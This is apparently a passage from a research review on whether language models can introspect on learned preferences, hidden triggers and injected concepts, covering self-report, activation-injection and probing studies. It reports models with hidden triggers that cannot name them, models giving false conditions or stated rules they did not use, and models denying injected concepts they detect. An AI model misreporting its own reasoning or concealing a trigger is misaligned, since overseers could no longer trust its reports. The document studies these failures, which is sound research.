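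They don't claim to have shown introspection. Training a model to choose by certain weights may also have disposed it to state those weights without introspecting. They also note that the trained models came close to the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people choosing homes, though those people used their own preferences rather than random ones they had learned.

### Stating the behaviour without the cue

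A model trained to report on itself may still fail to mention the cues it uses. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a way for an auditor to ask a fine-tuned model what it has learned, if the auditor has the model's training data or something similar. The method recovered some correct information in every setting tested, including several where an earlier method had recovered none, and it roughly halved the rate of false claims.

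The reports described what a model did, but not the condition that triggered it. A model that had learned to switch to French whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt might report the switch but leave out the marker. Often it gave a false condition instead, such as the user greeting it in Spanish. Betley and colleagues had similarly found that models with hidden triggers could sometimes tell that they had one, but could not name it without special training. Such reports omit the cue, here the marker or trigger, which is what a study of tacit knowledge most needs.

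Some training makes a model's self-reports worse. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, taught a model with 8 billion weights to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in its recipes. One version learned from recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, and another was rewarded for leaving them out. The share of dishes free of all five rose from 4% to about 90% in both versions.

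Agarwal then asked the models to list the ingredients they would use for a dish, and then any they would avoid that a traditional chef would use. On average, the version trained on recipes named 0.16 of the five banned ingredients and the rewarded version named 0.07. The original model named 0.48, even though it had no ban to report. Adding 20 training examples that correctly listed the banned ingredients did not help.

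These models may have known more than they could write. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would put in a dish, the original model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes, but the trained versions did so for only 36% and 14%. Training had made them less likely to write the names of these ingredients, which a report of the ban has to include. Letting the models answer by picking numbers from a printed list of ingredients would avoid this problem.

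Agarwal argues that the models still had access to the ban, because a model's statement of which ingredients it would use predicted the contents of its own recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for predictions based on how often each ingredient was usually absent. But in that analysis, garlic was absent from only 19% of dishes, which is impossible for a model that leaves out all five banned ingredients 90% of the time. The 19% figure seems to describe a model that had not learned the ban.

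### Reports that improve after behaviour

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's parameters, so Plunkett and colleagues could not examine its internal workings. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They again invented 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who shops for washing machines, and gave each character five random weights. They left the original models unchanged and trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to the layers.

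They tracked two correlations during training. Decision performance is the correlation between the weights fitted to the model's choices and the intended weights. Faithfulness is the correlation between the fitted weights and the weights in the model's reports. They never trained the model on reports.

| Saved copy of the 32-billion-weight model | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
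| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had therefore learned most of the preferences long before it could state them. An experimenter who stopped at step 1,000 would have correctly concluded that its knowledge was tacit at that point, but would not have seen that further training on the same choices enabled the model to state what it had learned.

Before this training, all but the smallest model reported how much weight they gave each attribute more accurately than chance, presumably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training on random preferences disrupted this agreement. Models of every size learned to choose well, with decision performance of about 0.9, but only the largest model's reports began to match its choices again. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with clearly negative faithfulness scores, so they tended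 to report liking attributes that they chose against.

Training does not always produce the late improvement. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings for the 32-billion-weight model and kept the one that scored best on an average of decision performance and faithfulness, so their result shows that accurate reports can emerge without training on reports, but not how often they will. They also trained models from another family, Gemma-4. In some runs, the 31-billion-weight version learned both to choose well and to report well, while in others it learned only to choose well. No run began producing good reports long after it began producing good choices.

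The delay also disappeared when the Qwen model could reason in writing before it answered. Its reports were then fairly accurate throughout, although the researchers checked this in only one run. A model that reasons could work through several hypothetical choices and infer its weights from the options it favours. An outside observer could do the same with the model's real choices, so accurate reports of this kind would not require direct access to the weights.

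### Where the preferences are stored

While a network computes a single token, each layer can use the output of earlier layers but not later ones. Atkinson and colleagues therefore asked whether the model that was good at reporting its preferences encoded them in different layers from the model that was bad at it.

They took the two saved copies of the 32-billion-parameter model, which has 64 layers, and removed the adapter from one layer after another, starting from either the first layer or the last. They recorded how many layers they had to strip before the model's choices and reports no longer reflected the intended weights. The critical layers came five or six layers earlier in the step 3,000 copy than in the step 1,000 copy.

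Their explanation is that a model's ability to put stored information into words comes from its original training and uses only what is available by a certain depth in the network. Preferences that enter the computation later can still influence a choice between A and B, but they come too late to influence a report.

To test this, they controlled where a model could store its preferences. When they had trained all 40 layers of the 14-billion-weight model, it had learned to choose well but report badly. They then attached adapters to only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. The model still chose well, with decision performance of at least 0.75, and its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, faithfulness was around zero or below, so the improvement wasn't due only to training fewer weights.

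This is stronger evidence than the layer removal, because the reports changed when the researchers moved the information. It also illustrates one of the reasons for silence, that information may guide behaviour without reaching the process that produces speech. The 14-billion-weight model had the words and the ability to report preferences, but ordinary training had stored the preferences where that ability could not use them.

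The researchers can't yet explain why longer training moved preferences to earlier layers in the larger model. They also can't explain the negative scores, though they suspect these come from preferences stored in late layers.

### Comparing how a model chooses and how it reports

A faithful report might still be ungrounded. Atkinson and colleagues looked for a sign of grounding that someone could check without reading the report. If the same parts of the network produce both the choices and the reports, the two have a common cause, much as in Davies's definition of tacit knowledge.

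They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned one new character's preferences from the same data, each through a small new adapter. One adapter was attached to the copy from step 1,000 and the other to the copy from step 3,000. Both models chose well, but faithfulness was below 0.3 for the step-1,000 model and above 0.9 for the step-3,000 model.

For each part of the new adapter, the researchers estimated how much it contributed to the model's choices and how much it contributed to its reports. To do this, they turned the adapter up in steps from off to full strength and attributed the resulting changes in the output to its parts. This gave two long lists of numbers, a for choices and b for reports. They compared the lists by cosine similarity:

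similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a, and |b| is defined the same way for b. The similarity is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions, and near 0 if the two lists are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36.

The contributions of individual layers were consistent with the earlier explanation. In the faithful models, layer 38 contributed most to both choices and reports. In the unfaithful models, layer 38 contributed most to the reports, but layer 49 contributed most to the choices.

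These contributions are only estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the faithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

The similarity score separates groups better than it classifies single models. If the scores were normally distributed with the reported spreads, a randomly chosen faithful model would score higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a low score is also ambiguous. A faithful model with a low score could be a "correct confabulator", which states its preferences accurately through a process unconnected to its choices.

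Another weakness of the design is that every faithful model used the copy from step 3,000 and every unfaithful one used the copy from step 1,000, so longer training, rather than faithfulness, could explain the difference in similarity. Comparing characters within a single copy avoids this problem. Across the 100 original characters in the copy from step 1,000, similarity rose only slightly with faithfulness (correlation 0.20, interval 0.01 to 0.38). The researchers call this "a sign of life rather than a standalone finding".

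In all these studies, models learned simple weighted sums of five named attributes through small adapters. The researchers had chosen the true weights themselves, and they needed those weights to tell which models were faithful. Nobody has yet shown that the same signature appears when a model reports on something more complicated, such as why it judged an essay to be weak.

### Explaining examples that are still in view

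A model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Explaining what it learned should then be easier, because it can look at the examples while it writes. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, found that even Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, often explained such examples badly. They gave the model 60 labelled points on a plane, arranged in patterns such as spirals and checkerboards, and asked it to label a grid of other points and explain its rule. They then drew the boundary implied by the stated rule and compared it by eye with the true pattern.

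| Predictions matched the pattern | Explanation matched the pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

Claude's explanation was wrong about the data in 14 of the 20 tasks. In ten of those, Claude also predicted badly, so the explanation could still have described its method accurately. The other four, where it predicted well but explained the data badly, are the clearest evidence that the stated rule was not the one it used.

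Claude may have had no rule to state. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared Claude's predictions with those of many standard methods. One of the closest gives each point the label of the nearest example, and it agreed with Claude on 91% of the grid. A model that works roughly this way can trace a spiral without representing one. If Claude worked this way, an accurate report would have been "I went by the nearest examples". Claude instead gave a rule about shapes, much as people in the weather task named strategies that did not fit their predictions.

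In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether models classify pictures better when they have to explain their answers. They gave four models one or five labelled examples from each of two to four classes, such as breeds of cat and dog, and asked them to classify a new picture. The models gave either a label alone or a label with an explanation, which took one of four formats ranging from ordinary prose to formal logic.

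Explaining did not help these models classify, and it harmed them substantially only when the format was hard to write. Their average accuracy was 93.8% with no explanation, about 0.2 percentage points lower when they explained in prose, and 90.1% when they explained in formal logic. Most of the fall with formal logic came from the smallest of the four models, which dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%.

A correct label did not guarantee a correct explanation. A model could name a flower's species correctly but miscount its petals. When another model graded the explanations, those that named features distinguishing the chosen class from the alternatives accompanied correct labels more often, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 in three of the four formats. This may be partly because a wrong label has few true features to support it. The grader also saw only the picture and the answer, so it could not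 tell whether the model had used the features it named, and a fluent but made-up explanation could score as well as one that reported the features the model used.

Reasons seem to be more useful during training. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, fine-tuned a small model to judge whether users' prompts were safe. Training an adapter to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, while training it to write an empty sentence of the same length did not improve accuracy. Because the model writes its verdict first, the reason cannot directly influence that verdict, so the benefit must come from how training on reasons changed the weights. But a model can learn from good reasons and still not report its own. For example, it might write that a prompt asks for help with a crime when it based its verdict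 on the prompt's length.

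## Whether a model's self-reports draw on its internal states

A language model can describe itself correctly without drawing on its internal states. For example, it may say that it is a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it learned that answer in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives this as an example of a report that is accurate but ungrounded. The model would say the same if its developers had secretly used another design.

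A model can also take the right answer from its input. If a question concerns an obscure village, the model can report that it is unsure because hardly anyone knows much about such places. It can also infer the answer from what it has already written. If it has just produced three paragraphs about the sea, it can infer that something is pushing it towards the sea, but so could anyone who read them. Researchers who test models for introspection try to rule out these alternatives, but they disagree about how much more introspection requires.

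### Three definitions

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes the least demanding definition of introspection. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and that state or mechanism helped to cause the report.

Comșa and Shanahan applied this to two reports by Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its writing process, saying it had read the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not have done this, and Comșa and Shanahan concluded that it was imitating what human writers say about their work. In the other, Gemini judged whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, was high or low. A high temperature makes the writing odder, and Gemini could notice the oddness in its own text. Comșa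 and Shanahan accepted this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting affected the report, though only through the text.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report, but anyone else in the room could have learned of it the same way. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their reason is practical. If a model's reports about itself are no better than an outsider's, we could use the outsider's reports instead.

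Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state. The description must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through text the model has already written. It must also come from what he calls a metacognitive representation, which means the model has registered a fact about its own state before putting it into words. This last criterion excludes a model that begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" only because researchers have stimulated that word.

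Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a similar requirement in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state are unusually large. This rule could detect interference very reliably without representing the hidden state *as* a hidden state. The table shows how the definitions differ.

| Case | Causal link | Advantage over an observer | Representation of own state |
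|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting a learned fact about language models | No | No | No |
| Guessing the temperature from one's own text | Yes | No | No |
| Silently working out an answer in order to predict it | Yes | Only if the observer cannot run the model | No |
| An alarm triggered by large activations | Yes | Yes, if the observer sees only text | No |

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an observer can. They fine-tuned a model to answer questions about what it would do, such as whether its reply to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour, then compared how well the two predicted the first model's replies to new prompts. The first model's predictions were more accurate. They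 remained accurate after the researchers changed its behaviour, so it was not merely repeating a fixed description of itself.

The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Models could not predict features of their own long replies, and they had no advantage in predicting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

Binder and colleagues also pointed out that a model could succeed by self-simulation, silently computing the reply it would give and then checking that reply for the feature in question. An English speaker can do the same to find out whether she would say "the big red barn" or "the red big barn", by trying both in her head. Singh and colleagues accept that this involves privileged access, because an observer who sees only the prompt does not have the simulated reply. But the model gets the feature from the result of an ordinary computation and does not need to represent that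 computation.

The objection matters for the study of tacit knowledge whichever definition one prefers, because simulating a judgement doesn't reveal the cue behind it. A chick sexer could predict exactly which birds she would call male without learning anything about how she tells. She might work out her cue by imagining many birds that differ in one feature at a time, but she would then be experimenting on herself, much as a psychologist would.

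### Grammar and temperature

The observer in Binder and colleagues' experiment was a different model, which may have been worse at the task for reasons unrelated to introspection. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) used a closer comparison in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where the probabilities a model assigns show directly what it has learned. A model that has learned subject-verb agreement in English will give "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than "The keys is on the table".

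Song, Hu and Mahowald also asked each model in words about the same material. If a model's answers came from introspection, they should match its own probabilities better than those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. The researchers found no closer match. The models often answered correctly, but they could do that from knowledge of English alone.

This is the closest equivalent in machines to asking speakers about the grammar that Chomsky thought they knew tacitly. The test is strict, perhaps too strict to detect weak access to internal states. If two models agree about 95% of sentences, only the remaining 5% can provide evidence of introspection.

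Song, Lederman and colleagues then repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models, at settings from 0 to 2. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then judged its own temperature. The models' answer was nearly always "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the setting.

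In a second study, models judged whether sentences had been written at a clearly low or clearly high temperature. A model judging its own sentence was no more accurate than a different model given the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than guessing.

However, temperature is an odd choice for testing access to hidden states. The setting takes effect after the network has computed its scores for the next token, so it affects the hidden states only through the chosen words, once they come back as input. The models therefore had no separate internal record of the temperature to report. The result counts against Comșa and Shanahan's example, but it is only weak evidence about whether models can report states they do have.

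### Injecting a concept

Lindsey avoided this problem by inserting a state he had chosen into the model. To represent a word such as "dust", he recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. The result is a long list of numbers called a concept vector. He told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed anything, adding the vector to one layer's output while it replied.

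He counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, identified the concept, and answered yes before using the word for it. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

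On most trials, the model failed to report the injected concept. Once, after researchers injected the concept "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. This is a very small example of tacit knowledge, because the concept plainly influenced the model's words but the model did not report noticing it.

Lindsey tested some mundane explanations. A vector might make a model more likely to say yes to anything, so he injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It did not say yes more often. A vector might also make the model report an injection only as a way to mention the concept, so he invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. The detection rate was still 18%. But when he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies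 suggested awareness of the concept.

A success rate of 20% could also mean that models are reluctant to claim they detect injected concepts. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and later asked the model about them. It reported 0.3% of the injections. When the prompt included a document arguing that introspection is possible for AI systems, it reported 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied an injection, the researchers found clear signs of it in the middle layers, though these signs faded towards the final layers. Asking without the document was therefore not a sensitive enough test of whether the model could detect injections.

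The model was worse at identifying the injected concept. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts with certainty takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, about a third of the maximum. In 2026, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald reached a similar conclusion with other open models, which could often detect that something was wrong but then guessed a common word. A model's report that something is there may therefore be grounded even when the concept it names in the same sentence is a guess.

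*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests why denial is so common. In its account, some features carry evidence of an injection and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise produce the answer "no". A weak injection would fail to suppress them. The paper also reports that introspection conflicts with the mechanisms behind refusing requests in many models, so training a model to refuse may also make it deny what it could detect.

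### When the input is enough

Singh and colleagues re-examined earlier experiments in which models seemed to read their own hidden states. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) computed a number from a model's hidden state for each of many sentences and sorted the sentences into two groups by that number. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, and they took this as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

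But the groups also differed in meaning. When the number came from a classifier trained to detect wrongdoing, "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" would tend to fall in one group and "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" in the other, so a reader could sort such sentences without access to the model's hidden states. When Singh and colleagues made the labels depend on an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, unrelated to right and wrong, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. In a version without moral labels, they trained a simple classifier on the word embeddings alone, before the network had processed them, and it matched or beat the model.

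They found the same problem in a 2026 experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by claiming that Rome was the capital of France. The experimenters used the model's hidden states to measure how strongly it held the true belief and the false one, and sorted the results into three levels. The model then had to predict the level from labelled examples. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time about the true belief and 42% about the false one. Simple classifiers that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 57% and 50% of the time.

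The classifiers' success shows that the model could have achieved its score without using its hidden states, so the score is not evidence that it used them. Their success does not show that the model relied on the names, because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples and the model was given 30.

Injection experiments avoid this objection because the input stays the same, but Singh and colleagues raise a different one. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my present state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only the second would have passed. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues used what they call a gaslight condition. They injected nothing and instead opened the prompt with sentences telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept, such as sushi, and had to relate everything to it.

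Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between an injection and no injection. They seldom reported injections on ordinary prompts and detected a fair number of the real ones. But they often called the obsessive prompt an injection. When Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama scored near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

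The obsessive prompt does put sushi into a model's hidden states, so a model that answers "injection" may have correctly detected the concept there and been wrong only about its source. Singh and colleagues grant that a model that really monitors its own states could make this mistake. They conclude that the two-option test cannot establish introspection, but they do not claim that the models lack it. They could not test Claude because only Anthropic can alter its hidden states. Lindsey reports that Claude models could copy out a sentence and also name a concept injected over the same words, so they can distinguish text from injection in at least some conditions.

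### Finding the altered word

Zou, Sun and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026). They gave three small open models a list of ten labelled words and added a concept vector to the hidden state at one of the words, or at none. The model had to name the label of the word where the vector was added, or answer "none", so a general tendency to say yes would not help it pick the right word. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not learn anything from its own output either.

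The table gives the results when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order. Choosing a position at random would be right 10% of the time.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found an injected concept | 48.3% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Found an equally large change in a random direction | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Found a replaced word, with nothing injected | 1.0% | 9.6% | 3.2% |
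| Named a position when nothing had changed | 3.3% | 30.0% | 6.7% |

Accuracy depended heavily on the labels. When the digits were in a random order, Llama detected only 36% of the injections and reported an injection on 87% of the unaltered prompts.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that produce the answer. They examined attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another. In each model, a set of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers, 3–4% of the total, influenced whether the model named any position. One or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it named.

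The researchers tested this division by copying the heads' outputs from one run into another. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another, the models named the word from the router heads' run 38–40% of the time and the word from the gate heads' run only 3–5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from an unaltered run, the models answered "none" far more often, even when the router heads still carried information about the injection's position.

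Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion. If the injection translated directly into a label, supplying the position should have been enough to produce a report. Instead, a separate stage controls whether the model reports what it has located. They also argue that the random directions count against Singh and colleagues' explanation, because a general detector of irregularities should have responded to them too.

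The comparison with random directions is not entirely fair. The researchers searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the model located best, and drew their test concepts from those. They also tuned the layer and strength of the injection to suit concepts, but did not select the random directions for success. Some of the gap may therefore reflect selection. A better control would use unselected concepts, or random directions chosen by the same search. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors in 9 of 100 trials when he made them strong enough.

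The experiment also had no equivalent of the obsessive prompt. Replacing one word in a list of unrelated words hardly makes the list unusual, so the models' failure to find replaced words does not show that they can distinguish a strange input from an internal change.

### Neurofeedback

Other researchers have asked whether models can change their hidden states on purpose. In human neurofeedback, a person in a scanner tries to make a circle on a screen grow. The circle's size depends on a pattern in her brain activity, but nobody tells her which pattern. Ji-An and colleagues reported that models could do something similar. However, their models could raise a "moral" score by writing, or planning to write, a kind sentence.

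*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, September 2026) removed that option. The researchers told a model to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and to maximise a score that it saw after each repetition. The score came from a probe that measured one feature of the model's hidden states, such as positive or negative tone. A more positive state earned a higher score in one condition and a lower score in another, and in a third the scores were random. Anyone who read the conversation would see the same sentence and a list of numbers.

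If the model could steer its own states, they should have moved in opposite directions in the first two conditions, but on sentences from film reviews they became more positive in all three conditions. At the end of the session there were still some differences in the expected direction. Across four models, three kinds of sentence, five layers and two measures, 45 of 120 tests were statistically significant after correction, but the effects were small. Of the 40 tests on film reviews, 24 were significant, compared with only 8 of the 40 on true and false statements.

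Chance alone would not produce 45 significant results, so the scores influenced the hidden states. Tone may have responded most because high scores are good news, and reading them could make a model's state slightly more positive. That would raise the score further when positive states earned points and lower it when negative states did, so the two conditions would diverge even if the model were not monitoring its internal states.

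Aoki and colleagues did not find reliable control, but they say this does not show that models lack the ability. Their experiment is also weak evidence about self-report, because noticing a state and changing it are different abilities. For example, most people can tell that their heart is racing but cannot slow it at will.

### What would settle the disagreement

Singh and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both accept that an injected vector can cause a model to correctly report an injection, and that no one could have made that report from the text alone. Such a report is introspective by Comșa and Shanahan's definition. The Singh and Zou groups disagree about two other points, only one of which an experiment could settle.

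An experimenter could combine the two designs to test whether the reports track changes to hidden states in particular or anything out of the ordinary. They would make an injection at one word in a list of ten and surround another word with text that made its hidden state just as unusual. The model would then have to say which word had the injection. If it picked the two words equally often, and the gate heads responded to both alike, it would be detecting irregularity. If it picked the injected word and the gate heads did not respond to the other, Singh and colleagues' explanation would fail for that model.

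Singh and colleagues suggest a related check for whether a model reports an intervention only because its activations are large. Researchers would make the activations large without intervening, and separately intervene without making them large. The model should not have been trained on the task in either case. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa fine-tuned a Qwen model to detect 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, but such training may create a detector specifically for that task.

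Zou and colleagues and Singh and colleagues also disagree about what "introspection" should mean. Zou and colleagues hold that noticing an irregularity in one's own state counts as introspective access, provided that the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation. Singh and colleagues want evidence that some state in the network is about another state. They would be more impressed if the rest of the network used the signal as information about its own processing, for instance if a model that detected an injection also became less confident in the answers it was computing at the time. The same question arises about the rats and monkeys whose bets followed their accuracy.

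### Reports of learned knowledge

People can often find out what a model has learned without needing it to introspect. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model to assess loan applications and asks it which cues it uses. The bank can compare the answer with cue weights fitted to the model's past decisions. If the two match, the answer is a useful summary of those decisions, whether or not it came from introspection.

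The source of the model's report matters for cases that the bank cannot check, such as a new kind of applicant or a cue that it never recorded. If the model described what lenders generally consider, it would have given the same answer even if it had picked up a habit of its own, such as marking down applicants who write in capital letters. Such a report would miss anything unexpected the model had learned, which is what the bank most needs to know. A report grounded in the model's internal states would have been different if the model had learned something different, and that gives the bank a reason to believe it beyond the cases already checked. The reason is not conclusive, because a model can detect a state and misname it, as the injection experiments showed.

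Those experiments also tested reports of injected concepts rather than learned knowledge. An injected concept is a pattern in the hidden states at one moment, whereas a learned cue weight is stored in the network's parameters and affects the hidden states only by changing how they respond to an input. Experiments in which models reported randomly chosen preference weights came closer to what the bank needs, though training may have taught the models the reports as well as the preferences. A direct test would edit the network to change one learned cue weight, without further training, and then ask the model again.

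## Reading learned knowledge from internal states

A researcher can also train a probe on a model's hidden states to look for what the model has learned, without asking it anything. If the probe is correct on questions that the model answers incorrectly, the model seems to have information that its answers don't reflect.

### How a probe works

A linear probe is the logistic judge with a model's activations as its cues. Suppose a hidden state had only two activations, and the researcher wants to know whether they carry the tense of a sentence. She records these values:

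| Sentence | Tense | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She walked home | Past | 3 | 1 |
| They sold the car | Past | 5 | 3 |
| He slept | Past | 8 | 6 |
| She walks home | Present | 1 | 3 |
| They sell the car | Present | 3 | 5 |
| He sleeps | Present | 6 | 8 |

The first activation minus the second is always 2 for the past-tense sentences and −2 for the present-tense ones. Neither activation is enough to identify the tense on its own, because each is 3 in one past-tense and one present-tense sentence. Training therefore gives the probe a positive weight on the first activation and a negative weight on the second. With weights of 1 and −1, the probe gives the past-tense sentences an 88% probability of being past tense and the present-tense sentences 12%. It would give 95% to a new sentence with activations of 7 and 4.

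Real hidden states have thousands of activations, and a linear probe with more activations than training examples can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore judge a probe only on examples it was not trained on. They usually train one probe for each layer and use a third set of examples to choose the best layer.

Researchers prefer linear probes because a weighted sum can compute so little. If a weighted sum of the model's internal values is enough to recover the tense, the model must already have done most of the processing needed to identify it. A large network trained as a probe might compute the tense itself.

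### Probes against stated answers

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights to test whether a model registers, before it starts to reply, what a request will require. Each request had three labels: whether the information has to be looked up, whether it needs processing, such as a calculation, and whether the request would change anything in the outside world. For example, finding this month's utility bills and paying the largest requires all three, while naming the element with the symbol Fe requires none.

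The researchers trained the probes on 1,600 labelled requests, using the hidden state at the last token before the reply. They also gave each model the definitions and four worked examples, then asked it to state the three labels. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 920 new requests.

| Label | Probe correct | Stated answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Has to be looked up | 97.3% | 78.8% |
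| Needs processing | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Changes something | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| All three | 94.0% | 68.0% |

On 29.6% of the requests, the probe got all three labels right and the model did not, while the reverse happened on 3.6%. The gaps for the other three models were 25 to 38 percentage points.

However, the probe was trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the model was given only four. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, the researchers labelled a question about Cristiano Ronaldo's current club as one that has to be looked up, although a model may well have an answer stored. The probe could learn from many examples how the researchers made such decisions, but the model had to infer this from a definition and four examples.

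Choo and colleagues also trained ordinary text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests. The best one used only short runs of words and letters, not hidden states, and got all three labels right 86.0% of the time, 18 points above Llama's stated answers. About two-thirds of the 26-point gap between the probe and the stated answers would therefore remain even if the hidden states gave the probe no information beyond what is in the wording. Input-only classifiers weakened some claims about introspection in the same way.

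The hidden states seem to hold more information than the wording of a request. The researchers wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions a report titled "Current Stock" but supplies the number it asks for. On these, the probe of Llama's hidden states got all three labels right 60.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the best text classifier. This is better evidence that the model represents what a request requires, but the comparison with stated answers covers only the ordinary requests.

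### Whether the probe learned the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much of a probe's success is its own doing. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech. For the control task, the researchers give every word a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb and "run" as a preposition. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them during its own training. The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

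selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural-network probes that identified parts of speech about equally well. A high score from a probe with low selectivity gives little information about the model.

The control assumes that random labels have nothing to do with the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. A hidden state usually carries the identity of the word, which is enough to determine its random label. The paper reports a probe that scored 94.3% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random ones. The control would make this probe look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite.

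A control is more useful if it tests for a short cut that the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it to answer directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting how early a state came. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. The real probes were still much better than the control at ranking helpful states above unhelpful ones, by about 28 percentage points in Llama. For Choo and colleagues' probes, the obvious short cut was the wording of the request, so their text classifiers were a more relevant control than random labels would have been.

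### What vision-language models leave unused

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, a projector converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. An early study, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), found that probes on the encoders of two small models could solve simple tasks, such as counting how many times two lines cross, with at least 99.47% accuracy, although complete models often failed these tasks.

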